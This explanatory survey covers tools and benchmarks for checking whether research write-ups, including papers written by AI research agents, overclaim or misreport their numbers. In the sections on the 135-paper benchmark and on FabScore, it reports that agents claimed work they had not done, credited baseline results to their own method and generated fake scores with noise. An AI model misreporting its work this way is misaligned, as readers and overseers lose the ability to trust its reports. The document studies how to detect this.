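# Checking prose claims in research write-ups against the numbers that support them

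## Which statements in a write-up go beyond its numbers?

The claims in a research write-up are the statements that its authors present as shown by their work. The evidence for a claim is the results, tables, figures, methods and records that a reader can check it against. Overclaiming means stating a finding more strongly, more broadly or more causally than that evidence supports, and it can happen even when every number is correct. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, which they call spin. *Analysing claims in NLP research* (Bleuze, 2024) cites a 2017 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found over-interpretation in the abstracts of 72% of 112 systematic reviews of diagnostic tests.

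AI research agents, language-model systems that run experiments and write up the results, now produce complete manuscripts. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often read these manuscripts without seeing the code, logs or intermediate files.

Bleuze distinguishes detecting overclaiming from the related tasks of fact-checking and exaggeration detection. Fact-checkers use a trusted outside source to judge whether a claim is true. Exaggeration detection compares a later text, such as a press release, with the article it draws on. To detect overclaiming, a checker compares a paper's claims with the work its authors did. A true claim can therefore still be an overclaim if that work did not show it.

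### Six sentences about six scores

In this invented example, a team compares its new method for answering reasoning questions, method A, with an older one, method B. A has a memory module that B lacks, and the two differ in a few other ways. The team trains each method three times, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples). It then tests every trained model on one dataset and records the percentage of correct answers.

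| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 71 | 72 | 73 |
| Method B | 70 | 71 | 72 |

The sentence "The averages are 72 and 71" relies on the six scores in the table and correct arithmetic. *What is the question?* (Leek and Peng, 2015) sorts data analyses into six types. Under that scheme, the sentence would be descriptive because it summarizes the data without interpreting them.

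"A scored higher on average" is safe as well, as long as the reader takes the past tense literally. "A scores higher" also covers runs that nobody has made. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges this mistake in its researchers' earlier reasoning, which was that one training recipe scored x and another scored y, so the second was worse. That assumes the first recipe would score x again. When the researchers varied only the seed, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which comes from testing on a limited set of questions.

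Now suppose the team writes "A significantly outperforms B". In a research paper "significantly" normally reports a statistical test, and the usual one here is the t-test, which divides the gap between the averages by its standard error. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1, so

t = (72 − 71) / √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.22

With four degrees of freedom (six scores minus two estimated averages), the two-sided p-value is about 0.29. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2017), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The model here is that A and B have the same true average, in which case a gap at least this large relative to the spread would turn up about 29% of the time, far above the customary 5% threshold. A reader can therefore test the sentence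 using the table, and it fails. The table doesn't show that the methods are equal either, because the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −1.3 to 3.3 points.

More runs could settle it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates that when the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per method and a 2-point gain needs about 99. The number depends on the ratio of the gain to the standard deviation, so the invented team, with a 1-point gap and a standard deviation of 1, also needs about 16 runs per method, but it has three. Three can be enough when the gap is large relative to the spread. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) reports three runs for each of four model designs, and its proposed design beat every alternative at p < 0.005, although the differences in prediction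 error were in the second decimal place. In many papers, readers can't tell whether the gap is large enough. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The table doesn't contain the evidence needed to judge the remaining three sentences. "A reasons better in general" needs results from other datasets and evidence that this dataset measures reasoning. Psychologists call the second requirement construct validity, which is how far a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of exam problems meant to be solved without a calculator. These problems use convenient numbers, so a good score does not predict performance on larger ones. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in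 *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a "reading comprehension" task on news passages in which a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several. Even a genuine high score on that task would not have justified the claim "comprehends what it reads". According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, which makes this perhaps the easiest overclaim to miss.

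"The gain comes from A's memory module" is a causal claim, so it needs a comparison in which only the module changes. The standard way to get one is an ablation, in which the team removes the module from A, changes nothing else and reruns the tests. Without such a comparison, the gain may have come from one of A's other changes or from more careful tuning. Lipton and Steinhardt recount that Melis and colleagues traced a series of published improvements to better tuning, though the original papers had credited new network designs. They also warn that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. For instance, if two components can stand in for each other, removing either one alone changes little. In the invented case, the six runs have not established that there is a gain at all.

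Even a clean ablation would not support the claim that "the module works by helping the model plan". That claim requires a measure of planning separate from the test score, evidence that the module changes it, and evidence that better planning raises the score. The textbook chapter *Types of Questions* makes the same distinction with an example about diet. A randomized trial can show that eating more fruit and vegetables reduces viral illness without showing how. A well-known case in machine learning is batch normalization, a technique that made neural networks easier to train. The paper that introduced it explained the benefit in terms of "internal covariate shift", but Lipton and Steinhardt observe that it never defined the term precisely enough for anyone to judge whether the explanation was true. Later papers repeated the explanation as well known. The paper on dropout, another training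 technique, speculated just as freely when it compared the method to sexual reproduction, but it kept the comparison in a section headed "Motivation".

### Type, strength and scope

Leek and Peng think the most common failure in data analysis is mistaking the type of question. Their six types are descriptive, exploratory (looking for patterns that suggest a hypothesis), inferential (testing whether a pattern holds beyond the data), predictive, causal and mechanistic. The invented team has a descriptive result, but it makes an inferential claim by writing "significantly" and a causal one by crediting the module. Its sentence about planning is mechanistic as the textbook chapter uses the word, because it is about how an effect comes about. Leek and Peng's article uses the word more narrowly, for effects that follow always and deterministically.

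The typology is less useful for "in general", where the problem is scope, the range of populations, datasets or settings a claim is said to cover. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) breaks a claim into four parts: the hypothesis, its strength, its boundary (called scope here) and its modal status, meaning whether the writer presents it as possible, supported, demonstrated and so on. Any one of these parts can go beyond the evidence and be corrected separately. "A reasons better in general" needs a narrower boundary. The planning sentence could stay if it had a hedge, a word such as "may" that weakens the writer's commitment. The alternative is to collect the missing evidence.

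Li also arranges claims on a seven-step ladder. A proposed hypothesis, the lowest step, needs to be little more than plausible and consistent with the literature. A claim of computational support needs baselines and ablations, a claim of a causal mechanism needs interventions and negative controls, and a claim that a finding is ready for use needs evidence of safety and efficacy. The ladder is a reporting template that each field has to fill in, and Li does not measure how well people can apply it.

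Li distinguishes the literal claim, which is what a sentence states, from the implied claim, which is what the title, abstract or framing leads readers to conclude. A checker that reads sentence by sentence can miss the implied claim. For example, "A scored higher on average" is true of the invented table, so a checker that compared the sentence with the table would pass it, even though the sentence suggests much more under the title "Memory makes language models reason".

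A write-up can also be more cautious than its numbers warrant. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "defensive writing" for qualifications that nothing in the writer's material supports. Adding "may" to the sentence about the averages would make it vaguer without making it more accurate.

### The research logic of a paper

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, turn these dependencies into a formal model, which they built to test whether AI reviewers notice when the reasoning fails. A paper has four kinds of building block: the method, the results it produces, the conclusions that the authors draw from the results, and the findings that sum up the conclusions as a contribution. The research logic is the chain of support running upward through them, and the model defines soundness from the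 top down:

- A paper is sound only if all its findings are sound.
- A finding is sound if and only if all its underlying conclusions are sound and jointly support it.
- A conclusion is sound if and only if all its underlying results are sound and jointly support it.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

Conclusions must jointly support a finding, and several sound ones can still leave a gap. Dycke and Gurevych locate overclaiming in this gap, where the conclusions do not together support the finding and the authors would usually need further ones. Suppose the invented team announces that memory modules improve reasoning. Its one sound conclusion is that A's average was higher than B's on this dataset. It would also need to show that the difference would persist in new runs, that the dataset represents reasoning,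 and that the module caused the difference. Support can also fail between results and conclusions, as it does when the team reads "significantly outperforms" into six scores.

Dycke and Gurevych treat soundness and convincingness as independent, so a compelling paper can still be unsound. They also hold that a reader needs background knowledge mainly to judge the method, and can check the higher links largely from the paper itself. That seems right for "significantly", because the paper reports the scores. It is more doubtful for "reasons better", because a paper may never discuss whether its dataset tests reasoning. Under their model, any overstatement, however slight, makes a finding unsound. Other papers grade the degree of overstatement, as *RIGOURATE* (2026) does on a scale from 0 to 1.

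### Fabricated, misattributed and overclaimed

A write-up can mislead about its results through fabrication, misattribution or overclaiming, and each calls for a different check. If the invented team reported an average of 75 for method A, and no run or calculation had produced that value, the number would be fabricated. If it wrote that method B reached 73, the number would be misattributed, because the records give 73 as the result of A's third run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues define misattribution as reporting a real value for the wrong experiment, metric or run, and they complain that commentary on AI-written papers tends to call every such failure fabrication. A write-up with neither fault can still overclaim. In "A, at 72 against 71, reasons better in general", both figures are traced numbers, meaning that a checker has matched each to the recorded result it is said to describe, but they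 don't show that A reasons better in general.

The first two faults can be hard to tell apart in practice. Failing to find a source for a number does not prove that someone made it up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that an agent may have computed the value and never saved it. Finding the value proves little either, because the same value can appear in several places. In the invented table, 72 is A's second run, B's third run and A's average.

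### How to score a checker

Researchers who build a checker for any of these faults usually compare its verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of the checker's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. If a checker checks 100 sentences, 20 of which overclaim, and flags 25, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%.

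Precision depends on how common overclaims are. If the same checker reads 100 sentences, only 4 of which overclaim, and still catches three quarters of the overclaims and flags one sound sentence in eight, it will catch 3 overclaims and wrongly flag 12 sound sentences, so its precision falls to 20%. Precision also depends on which verdict counts as positive. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count a number as positive when their checker certifies it as traceable, so their precision measures how often an approval is correct, whereas the precision of an overclaiming detector measures how often a flag is correct.

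Human labels are themselves uncertain, and an agreement coefficient measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. Full agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The commonest, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 claims, and each calls 90 of them supported. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. Dycke and Gurevych use a different coefficient, S, because most of their labels fall on one side. S takes chance to mean an even split between the labels, here 0.5, and for the same two raters it comes to 0.80. A coefficient of 0.44 in one study and 0.80 in another may thus describe the same behaviour.

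Some disagreement comes from ambiguous wording. Dycke and Gurevych asked people to judge whether deliberate edits damaged a paper's soundness, and agreement was low (S = 0.20). People disagreed partly over the inserted word "significant", which some readers take as a report of a statistical test and others as ordinary emphasis.

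## Does a traced number belong to the sentence that reports it?

Searching the agent's files for a reported number can show that the value exists there, but not its provenance, meaning which experiment, metric and run it came from. The same value can belong to several results, as 72 does in the invented table. Real result files hold thousands of values, and many of them coincide by chance once an author rounds them.

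### 135 papers with their files

Studying provenance requires papers and the complete files behind them, which journals rarely supply. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) released 135 papers by AI research agents, along with the complete files for each. They asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and say what a good one would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these problems, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, with no time limit.

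A language model, GPT-6-Astra, then graded every paper four times against two checklists. One covered the scientist's conditions, and the other covered integrity, such as whether the reported numbers trace to logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. A paper failed a checklist if it failed any item. No paper met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. The most common reasons were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not completed (68). Many papers failed for several reasons. The strict rule explains little of this, since requiring only 90% of the integrity items would have passed just ten more papers. The choice of judge matters more, because when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original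 judge had passed 6.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed all 540 original judgments to see which kinds of criteria the papers failed. Papers failed criteria on whether the paper matched its code 52% of the time, criteria on whether numbers could be traced 38% of the time, and criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as hard-coded results, about 1% of the time. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds where the agent had run nine.

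The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper, so its verdicts provide little information about most of the paper's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a tool that checks each number individually.

### How the checker works

The checker uses no language model, so the same files always produce the same verdicts. It first collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, then evaluates those with at least two significant digits. It skips plain integers, most of which are counts or years, so it would ignore the invented team's scores unless the team wrote them as 72% and 71%. For each number, it stores as context the surrounding 160 characters in prose, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

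It then collects every value in the agent's result files, together with the words that label it, such as a column header or file path. It leaves out the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

Next comes value matching. A recorded value u matches a reported value v with d decimal places if u rounds to v:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

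A recorded 0.87487 therefore matches a reported 0.8749. For percentages the checker also tries 100u, so that 0.0804 can match 8.04%.

A simple search would stop here. The checker goes on to measure how well each matching entry's labels fit the sentence. If C is the set of content words in the claim's context and E is the set of words labelling the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

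Suppose the context has 9 words, the labels have 4, and 3 words appear in both. Together they contain 10 different words, so s = 3 / (√10 × √9) ≈ 0.32. Shared words raise the score, and long, generic labels lower it. The checker sets aside bulk data, such as long arrays of raw values, then gives the claim the highest score among the remaining entries.

A high score can still be a coincidence when a file holds many similar numbers under similar labels. To guard against this, the checker invents ten decoys by moving the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It scores each decoy as though the paper had reported it, and computes

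p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real number) / 11

The main setting requires p ≤ 0.1, so the real number has to beat all ten decoys. If it does, and its score is at least 0.12, the checker marks it certified. If no usable entry matches the value, the checker marks it untraced. It marks everything else unattributed, meaning the value is in the files but the checker can't tie it to the sentence.

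Two sentences from the benchmark show the difference this makes. In one, an agent reported that half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one, 0.87487, is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certifies the number. In the other, the agent gave 0.1000 as the result of a "raw-sensor encoder". That value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match is a configuration setting, which the agent chose rather than measured. It scores 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. Human readers reached the same conclusions about both.

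### What human readers found

To evaluate the checker, members of the research team labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers without seeing its verdicts. They set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they judged 158 traceable and 53 unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed and 6 were missing from the files. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed, down from 89% in the sample.

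Some of the misattributions would change what a reader concludes. One agent credited its proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that its files recorded for the baseline. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different experiment. A third gave 1.57 as a measure of hardware overhead, but the only match was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

The labels look fairly dependable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers. Agreement (κ) was 0.75 at first and rose to 0.89 after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the team's written rules.

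Simple value matching failed badly against these labels, accepting 95% of the unsupported numbers in the papers used for development and 87% in those held back for the final test. The full checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of the 85 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On the held-back papers it was right 27 times out of 29. The word-overlap score raised precision from 77% to 92%, while the decoy test added nothing to precision on the human-labelled numbers. But when the team deliberately made values wrong, the decoy test cut the share certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. That protection would matter more with an agent that invented numbers than it did in this sample.

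The weakness is recall. On the held-back papers, the checker certified only an estimated 34% of the traceable numbers.

A language model had much higher recall than the checker but was worse at rejecting misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the context of each number and the three best-matching entries. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of them misattributed, whereas the checker had accepted 7. The two work well together, because both accepted 52 of the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable.

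### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker did not certify 126 of the labelled numbers, but human readers traced 80 of those to the right source. The checker's precision is 92% when it approves numbers, but it would be only 37% (46 out of 126) if people used a missing certificate to flag bad ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 cases the checker had found the right entry, but the score fell just short, typically because the sentence listed several results and the extra words diluted the overlap. In 18 cases another entry scored higher, often a log line. The last 6 came from dense grids of similar results, where the decoys scored as well as the real number. None of these misses is evidence against the agent. The team recommends relying on the certificates and sending the remaining numbers to a person, perhaps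 after a language model has sorted them.

A certificate is also limited because it shows where a number came from but not whether the experiment was any good. If a script generates fake scores and saves them under a sensible label, the checker can certify them.

### Two tools that also look at the code

Catching fake scores of that kind requires reading the code. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) uses a coding agent to extract the numbers from a paper's tables, figures and results section. The agent compares each number with the code and logs, and runs experiments where reading is not enough. It then chooses one of six verdicts: verified, fabricated data, fabricated experiment, fabricated result, no code, or insufficient evidence.

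Across 144 AI-written papers and 6,978 claims, the agent verified half, could not settle 28.8% and labelled 21.2% fabrications. Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" broadly, so the 21.2% includes more than invented numbers. It also covers real results taken from the wrong run, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues would call misattribution, and real output from code that doesn't do what the paper describes. In a clear case of invention, one conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5% that its code had produced by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore flagged in 30 papers, a precision of 98.6%. They examined only the flagged claims, so FabScore's recall is unknown.

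In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that records the source of each claim as it writes. Their standard, Chain-of-Evidence, divides claims into citations, numbers, descriptions of methods, and conclusions, and requires all four to trace to evidence. Their audit of 75 papers from five research agents is narrower, testing only whether the headline score can be reproduced, whether the code breaks the rules of the task, whether the references exist, and whether the code matches the described method. The score test does catch misattribution. In one paper by another system, AI Scientist-v2, the chosen solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a variant the system had tested separately.

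For ScientistOne's own papers, Meng and colleagues also report a "numerical claim provenance rate". The system tags each sentence containing a number with a line in its experiment log, and a program checks that the two numbers agree to within 5%. The program passed 627 of 639 claims (98.1%), and most of the 12 failures were parsing errors. This rate is weaker evidence than it sounds because the check can pass wrong numbers. If the logged value is 72, the program will accept anything from 68.4 to 75.6, which includes method B's average of 71 and the fabricated 75 from the earlier example. The system also chooses the log line for each sentence, and a match does not show that it chose the right one.

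### The sentences that these tools skip

Applied to the six sentences about methods A and B, the three tools cover roughly the following ground.

| Sentence | What at least one tool can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| "The averages are 72 and 71" | Whether the values come from the right results | Little |
| "A scored higher on average" | Any numbers quoted alongside it | The comparison itself |
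| "A significantly outperforms B" | A p-value, if the paper prints one | Whether the evidence justifies "significantly" |
| "A reasons better in general" | Nothing | Other datasets, and what the test measures |
| "The gain comes from A's memory module" | Whether the code contains the module | Whether the module caused the gain |
| "The module works by helping the model plan" | Nothing | Whether planning changed, and whether that mattered |

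So the tools properly examine only the first sentence. This is deliberate in FabScore, whose instructions tell the coding agent to ignore statements such as "Our method performs better" and "significant improvement" when they come without a performance number. The instructions also confine the agent to tables, figures and the results section, so it never checks the wording of the abstract or the conclusion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker treats the words around a number only as a set to compare with labels. Changing "A scored 72%" to "A reasons better, at 72%" would lower the overlap score slightly, because the new words match no label, but so would any harmless addition.

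Meng and colleagues call checking conclusions an open problem and report that phrases like "near-optimal" got past their system's own verifier. In one paper they audited, the task was to minimize a cost, but the paper treated higher values as better, so a result worse than the baseline looked like an improvement. The audit caught the paper because its headline number was also 26.7% away from the rerun. If the number had reproduced, a comparison of scores alone would have missed the reversed conclusion.

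The judge in *Into the Unknown* comes closest to checking the missing sentences, since it recorded misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 of the 135 papers. It uses a checklist tailored to each problem, which a general-purpose tool would not have. The XCIENTIST claim audit, a separate effort, examines whether an agent's conclusions follow from its own records.

Human researchers can also make this kind of mistake when all their numbers are correct, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues seem to do so in their own paper. They ran their checker on 99 of the benchmark's papers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. They conclude that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, not how easily the checker can read each agent's files, because among numbers that people had judged traceable, the checker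 certified 50% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 49% for the other agents combined.

But they built the labelled sample so that about 40% of it would be certified numbers, which pulls those two rates together whatever their true values. If the checker certifies 63% of an agent's numbers and 92% of those certificates are correct, it finds at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers, compared with an estimated third or so across all the agents. So some of the gap probably comes from how clearly the agents label their files.

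## How well can models check a claim against published text, tables and figures?

Number tracing can confirm that scores of 72 and 71 match their source without checking whether method A beat method B. In claim verification, a system instead receives the claim itself and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Models now score well on several test sets for this task. Whether those scores mean that models would also notice overclaiming depends on the kinds of false claims in the test sets.

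### Claims against abstracts

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, introduced the scientific version of the task and a dataset, SciFact, with 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly biomedical. They began with citation sentences, in which one paper describes what another found. Students and experts rewrote these as short claims about a single finding, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then read that abstract and chose a verdict. If they judged that the abstract supported or refuted the claim, they also marked the sentences that justified their choice. Annotators agreed fairly well on the verdicts (κ = 0.75).

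An automated system retrieves the abstracts most likely to bear on the claim, selects the relevant sentences and gives each abstract a verdict. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vladika and Matthes, 2023) describes this three-step design as the standard one in the field. It also notes that the meaning of the verdict "not enough information" varies between datasets. In SciFact it means that no candidate abstract contains suitable evidence, while in other datasets it means that the evidence itself leaves the question open. This verdict matters a lot for overclaiming, because the evidence for an overclaim usually falls short of the claim without contradicting it, as with the six scores in the invented table and the claim "A reasons better in general".

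SciFact also needed false claims, which citation sentences rarely supply because authors mostly describe the work they cite correctly. An expert in language processing therefore wrote negations of true claims, trying to avoid obvious words such as "not". This seems to have had limited success. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SCITAB*, sampled 100 of SciFact's refuted claims and found that 85 simply added a negation word. In the original experiments, a model that saw only the claims did poorly, so the wording did not fully reveal the answers. However, these negated claims differ from overclaims, which exaggerate a finding rather than reverse it.

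SciFact also takes its evidence from a different paper than the one containing the claim, so under Bleuze's distinction it is a test of fact-checking.

Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, made the search harder. They kept 279 of the claims and enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts. Since nobody could read them all, four systems nominated the claim–abstract pairs they were most confident about. Annotators judged the 732 nominated pairs and found evidence in 251. The researchers scored systems by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

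F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

SciFact-Open tested five systems and reported F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. All five scored at least 15 points lower than on SciFact, and the best fell from 72.5 to 52.4. Those systems are much weaker than current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The paper's observation about scope has held up better. Annotators compared how specific the claim and the evidence were in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 91. In 53 of these, the evidence was narrower than the claim. For example, one claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care, but the evidence covered only women with gynecological cancer. The annotators also rewrote each mismatched claim to fit its evidence. When the evidence was narrower, they narrowed the claim, which is how an overclaim of scope should be corrected.

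The paper's verdicts have no category for claims that are broader than their evidence. In its leading example, an abstract about thyroid cancer counts as support for the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk in general. A system trained on such labels could learn to accept overly broad claims.

### Claims against tables

Abstracts are an awkward standard because authors can overstate their results in them. Tables are closer to the results. To build the SciTab dataset, Lu and colleagues took 872 real sentences describing tables in computer science papers. They asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, to reverse the meaning of each sentence with as few edits as possible. They also had it write new claims about each table that the table could not settle. Computer science students then checked the results and removed claims that did not fit their labels. The dataset has 1,224 claims,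 of which the tables support 457, refute 411 and leave 356 undecided.

In a sample of 100 of these claims, checking each one took an average of 4.8 steps. For example, to check the claim that a "productivity" of 57.5% is 7.5% above random chance, a checker has to find the column headed "Prod.", know that chance here is 50%, and subtract.

In 2023 GPT-4 achieved a macro-F1 (F1 calculated separately for each verdict, then averaged) of 78.2 on supported and refuted claims, and 64.8 when undecidable claims were included. A trained human annotator scored 92.4 and 84.7. GPT-4 tended to label undecidable claims as either supported or refuted, which would be a serious weakness in a detector of overclaims.

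The later SciAtomic benchmark, from *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025), covers a wider range of tables, including ones from materials science, medicine and finance. Scores on SciTab have risen only modestly. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) describes MACE, in which one language-model agent plans the check, another carries it out and a third reviews it. With a large open model, Qwen-235B, MACE reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 across all three verdicts.

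Saha and colleagues call this state of the art. But another table in their paper gives 0.73 for the same model when it reasons step by step from a single prompt, and the table comparing MACE with earlier methods omits that result. A checker would find the claim supported if it saw only the comparison table, but not if it saw both, unless it took "state of the art" to cover only previously published systems. SciTab cannot test whether a checker catches this kind of conflict between tables, because it pairs every claim with a single table.

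### One claim, step by step

*SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a more explicit procedure. Suppose the invented team writes, "Method A scored one point higher than method B on average because its memory module helps the model plan."

SciLens first splits the claim into central parts, which decide the verdict, and background parts. Here the central parts are that A's average is higher than B's and that the difference is one point. The words about memory and planning would be background, because SciLens counts mechanisms, motivations and explanations as background.

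It then matches the central parts to the table. For each value it records the row, the column header, the number and the unit, such as "Method A, Run 1, 71, percent". The arithmetic comes next:

(71 + 72 + 73) / 3 = 72

(70 + 71 + 72) / 3 = 71

72 − 71 = 1

The verdict on claim c, given evidence e, follows a strict rule:

Supported(c, e) ⇔ e ⊨ a for every central part a of c

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The verdict is "refuted" if the evidence contradicts or lacks a central part of the claim. A background part counts against the claim only if the evidence directly contradicts it. Both central parts hold here, so SciLens should return "supported", even though the table contains nothing about memory or planning.

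Wang and colleagues defend this as a convention of scientific writing, because a table can show that a method ranks first without explaining why. That is a sensible way to judge the table, but judging the sentence that way means accepting without evidence the two claims that most need it: that the module caused the gain and that it did so by improving planning.

SciLens is stricter about other wording. A claim that uses "all", "only" or "best" fails on a single counterexample, while one that uses "slightly" or "similar" is judged on the overall pattern. If a claim mentions statistical significance, SciLens treats significance as a central part of the claim, so "A significantly outperforms B" should fail because the invented table shows no test result.

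Matching a claim to the right cells is often harder than the arithmetic. Lu and colleagues examined 50 wrong verdicts from a system that wrote small programs to check claims. Half came from linking the claim to the wrong cells, and another 22% from ambiguous wording, such as "significantly better". In an example from Saha and colleagues, a mining company's claim that 55.82% of its operational water was reused or recycled is correct for "All Operations". But the same table has a row with the same name under "Mining Operations", and using that row as the total would give about 75%.

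### Same sentence, altered evidence

Reversing a claim to make it false can leave clues in its wording, so Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered the evidence instead when they built *SciClaimEval*. They took sentences from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, and had annotators confirm that the table or figure supported each one. The annotators then changed the evidence so that it no longer supported the sentence, for instance by editing a cell, swapping two row names or exchanging labels in a legend. Most sentences therefore appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with the altered evidence, but a few have no altered version because nobody could find a sensible edit. The original release has 1,664 items, 876 supported and 788 refuted.

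This design allows a stricter measure, pair accuracy, which gives credit only if a model judges both versions correctly. A model that always answered "supported" would be right on half the paired items but have a pair accuracy of zero. Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25%.

On the test tables, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a macro-F1 of 82.3 but a pair accuracy of 65.6%. Much of the drop is expected because a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right. The two verdicts are equally common among the pairs, so macro-F1 is close to plain accuracy. A model that was right 82.3% of the time, with independent errors, would get both versions right in about 0.823² ≈ 68% of pairs.

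The two scores also reveal what kind of mistake the model made. If a is accuracy, b the share of pairs with both answers right and c the share with exactly one right, then

a = b + c/2, so c = 2(a − b) ≈ 2 × (0.823 − 0.656) ≈ 0.33

In about a third of the table pairs, o4-mini got exactly one of the two right, which means it gave the same verdict after the table was changed to contradict the claim.

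Newer models do somewhat better. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of them on the development set, the part of the data researchers may use while building their systems. The table below combines these results with those for SciLens. Every system judged one version at a time, although some also received the tables as text.

| System | Macro-F1 | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
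| Qwen3-VL-30B, single prompt | 76.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B with SciLens | 79.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 67.6 |
| o4-mini | 82.9 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 70.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.3 | 74.4 |

SciLens's procedure helped a small model considerably, but a stronger model with a plain prompt did better. The list does not include later models such as GPT-6-Astra, which graded the papers in *Into the Unknown*.

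A pair accuracy of 74.4% is probably closer to human performance than it looks. In a sample of 80 items, people had a macro-F1 of 87.9 on tables and 89.6 on figures. Ho and colleagues give no human pair accuracy, but squaring the table score (0.879) gives about 77%. Claude Fable 5 was right on 87.1% of table items and 85.3% of figure items, so it is roughly level with people on tables.

Some labels are also wrong. In one medical pair, the only edit was to make a p-value more significant. The direction of the effect didn't change, so the claim still held. Bao and colleagues reported the three clearest such cases, and the dataset's creators agreed to remove them.

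Even human-level accuracy may not be enough for checking whole papers, because precision falls when unsupported claims are rare. If 5% of claims were unsupported and a model judged both supported and unsupported claims correctly 86% of the time, only 24% of the claims it flagged would be unsupported. This problem doesn't show up in SciClaimEval because nearly half its items are unsupported.

### Why figures are harder

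o4-mini scored lower on the paired test items with figures (macro-F1 75.8, pair accuracy 53.3%) than on those with tables (82.3 and 65.6%). A table prints each label in line with its value. To read a figure, a model has to link a name to a color or marker in the legend, find the matching line or bar, and judge its position against an axis, and an error at any step can change the verdict.

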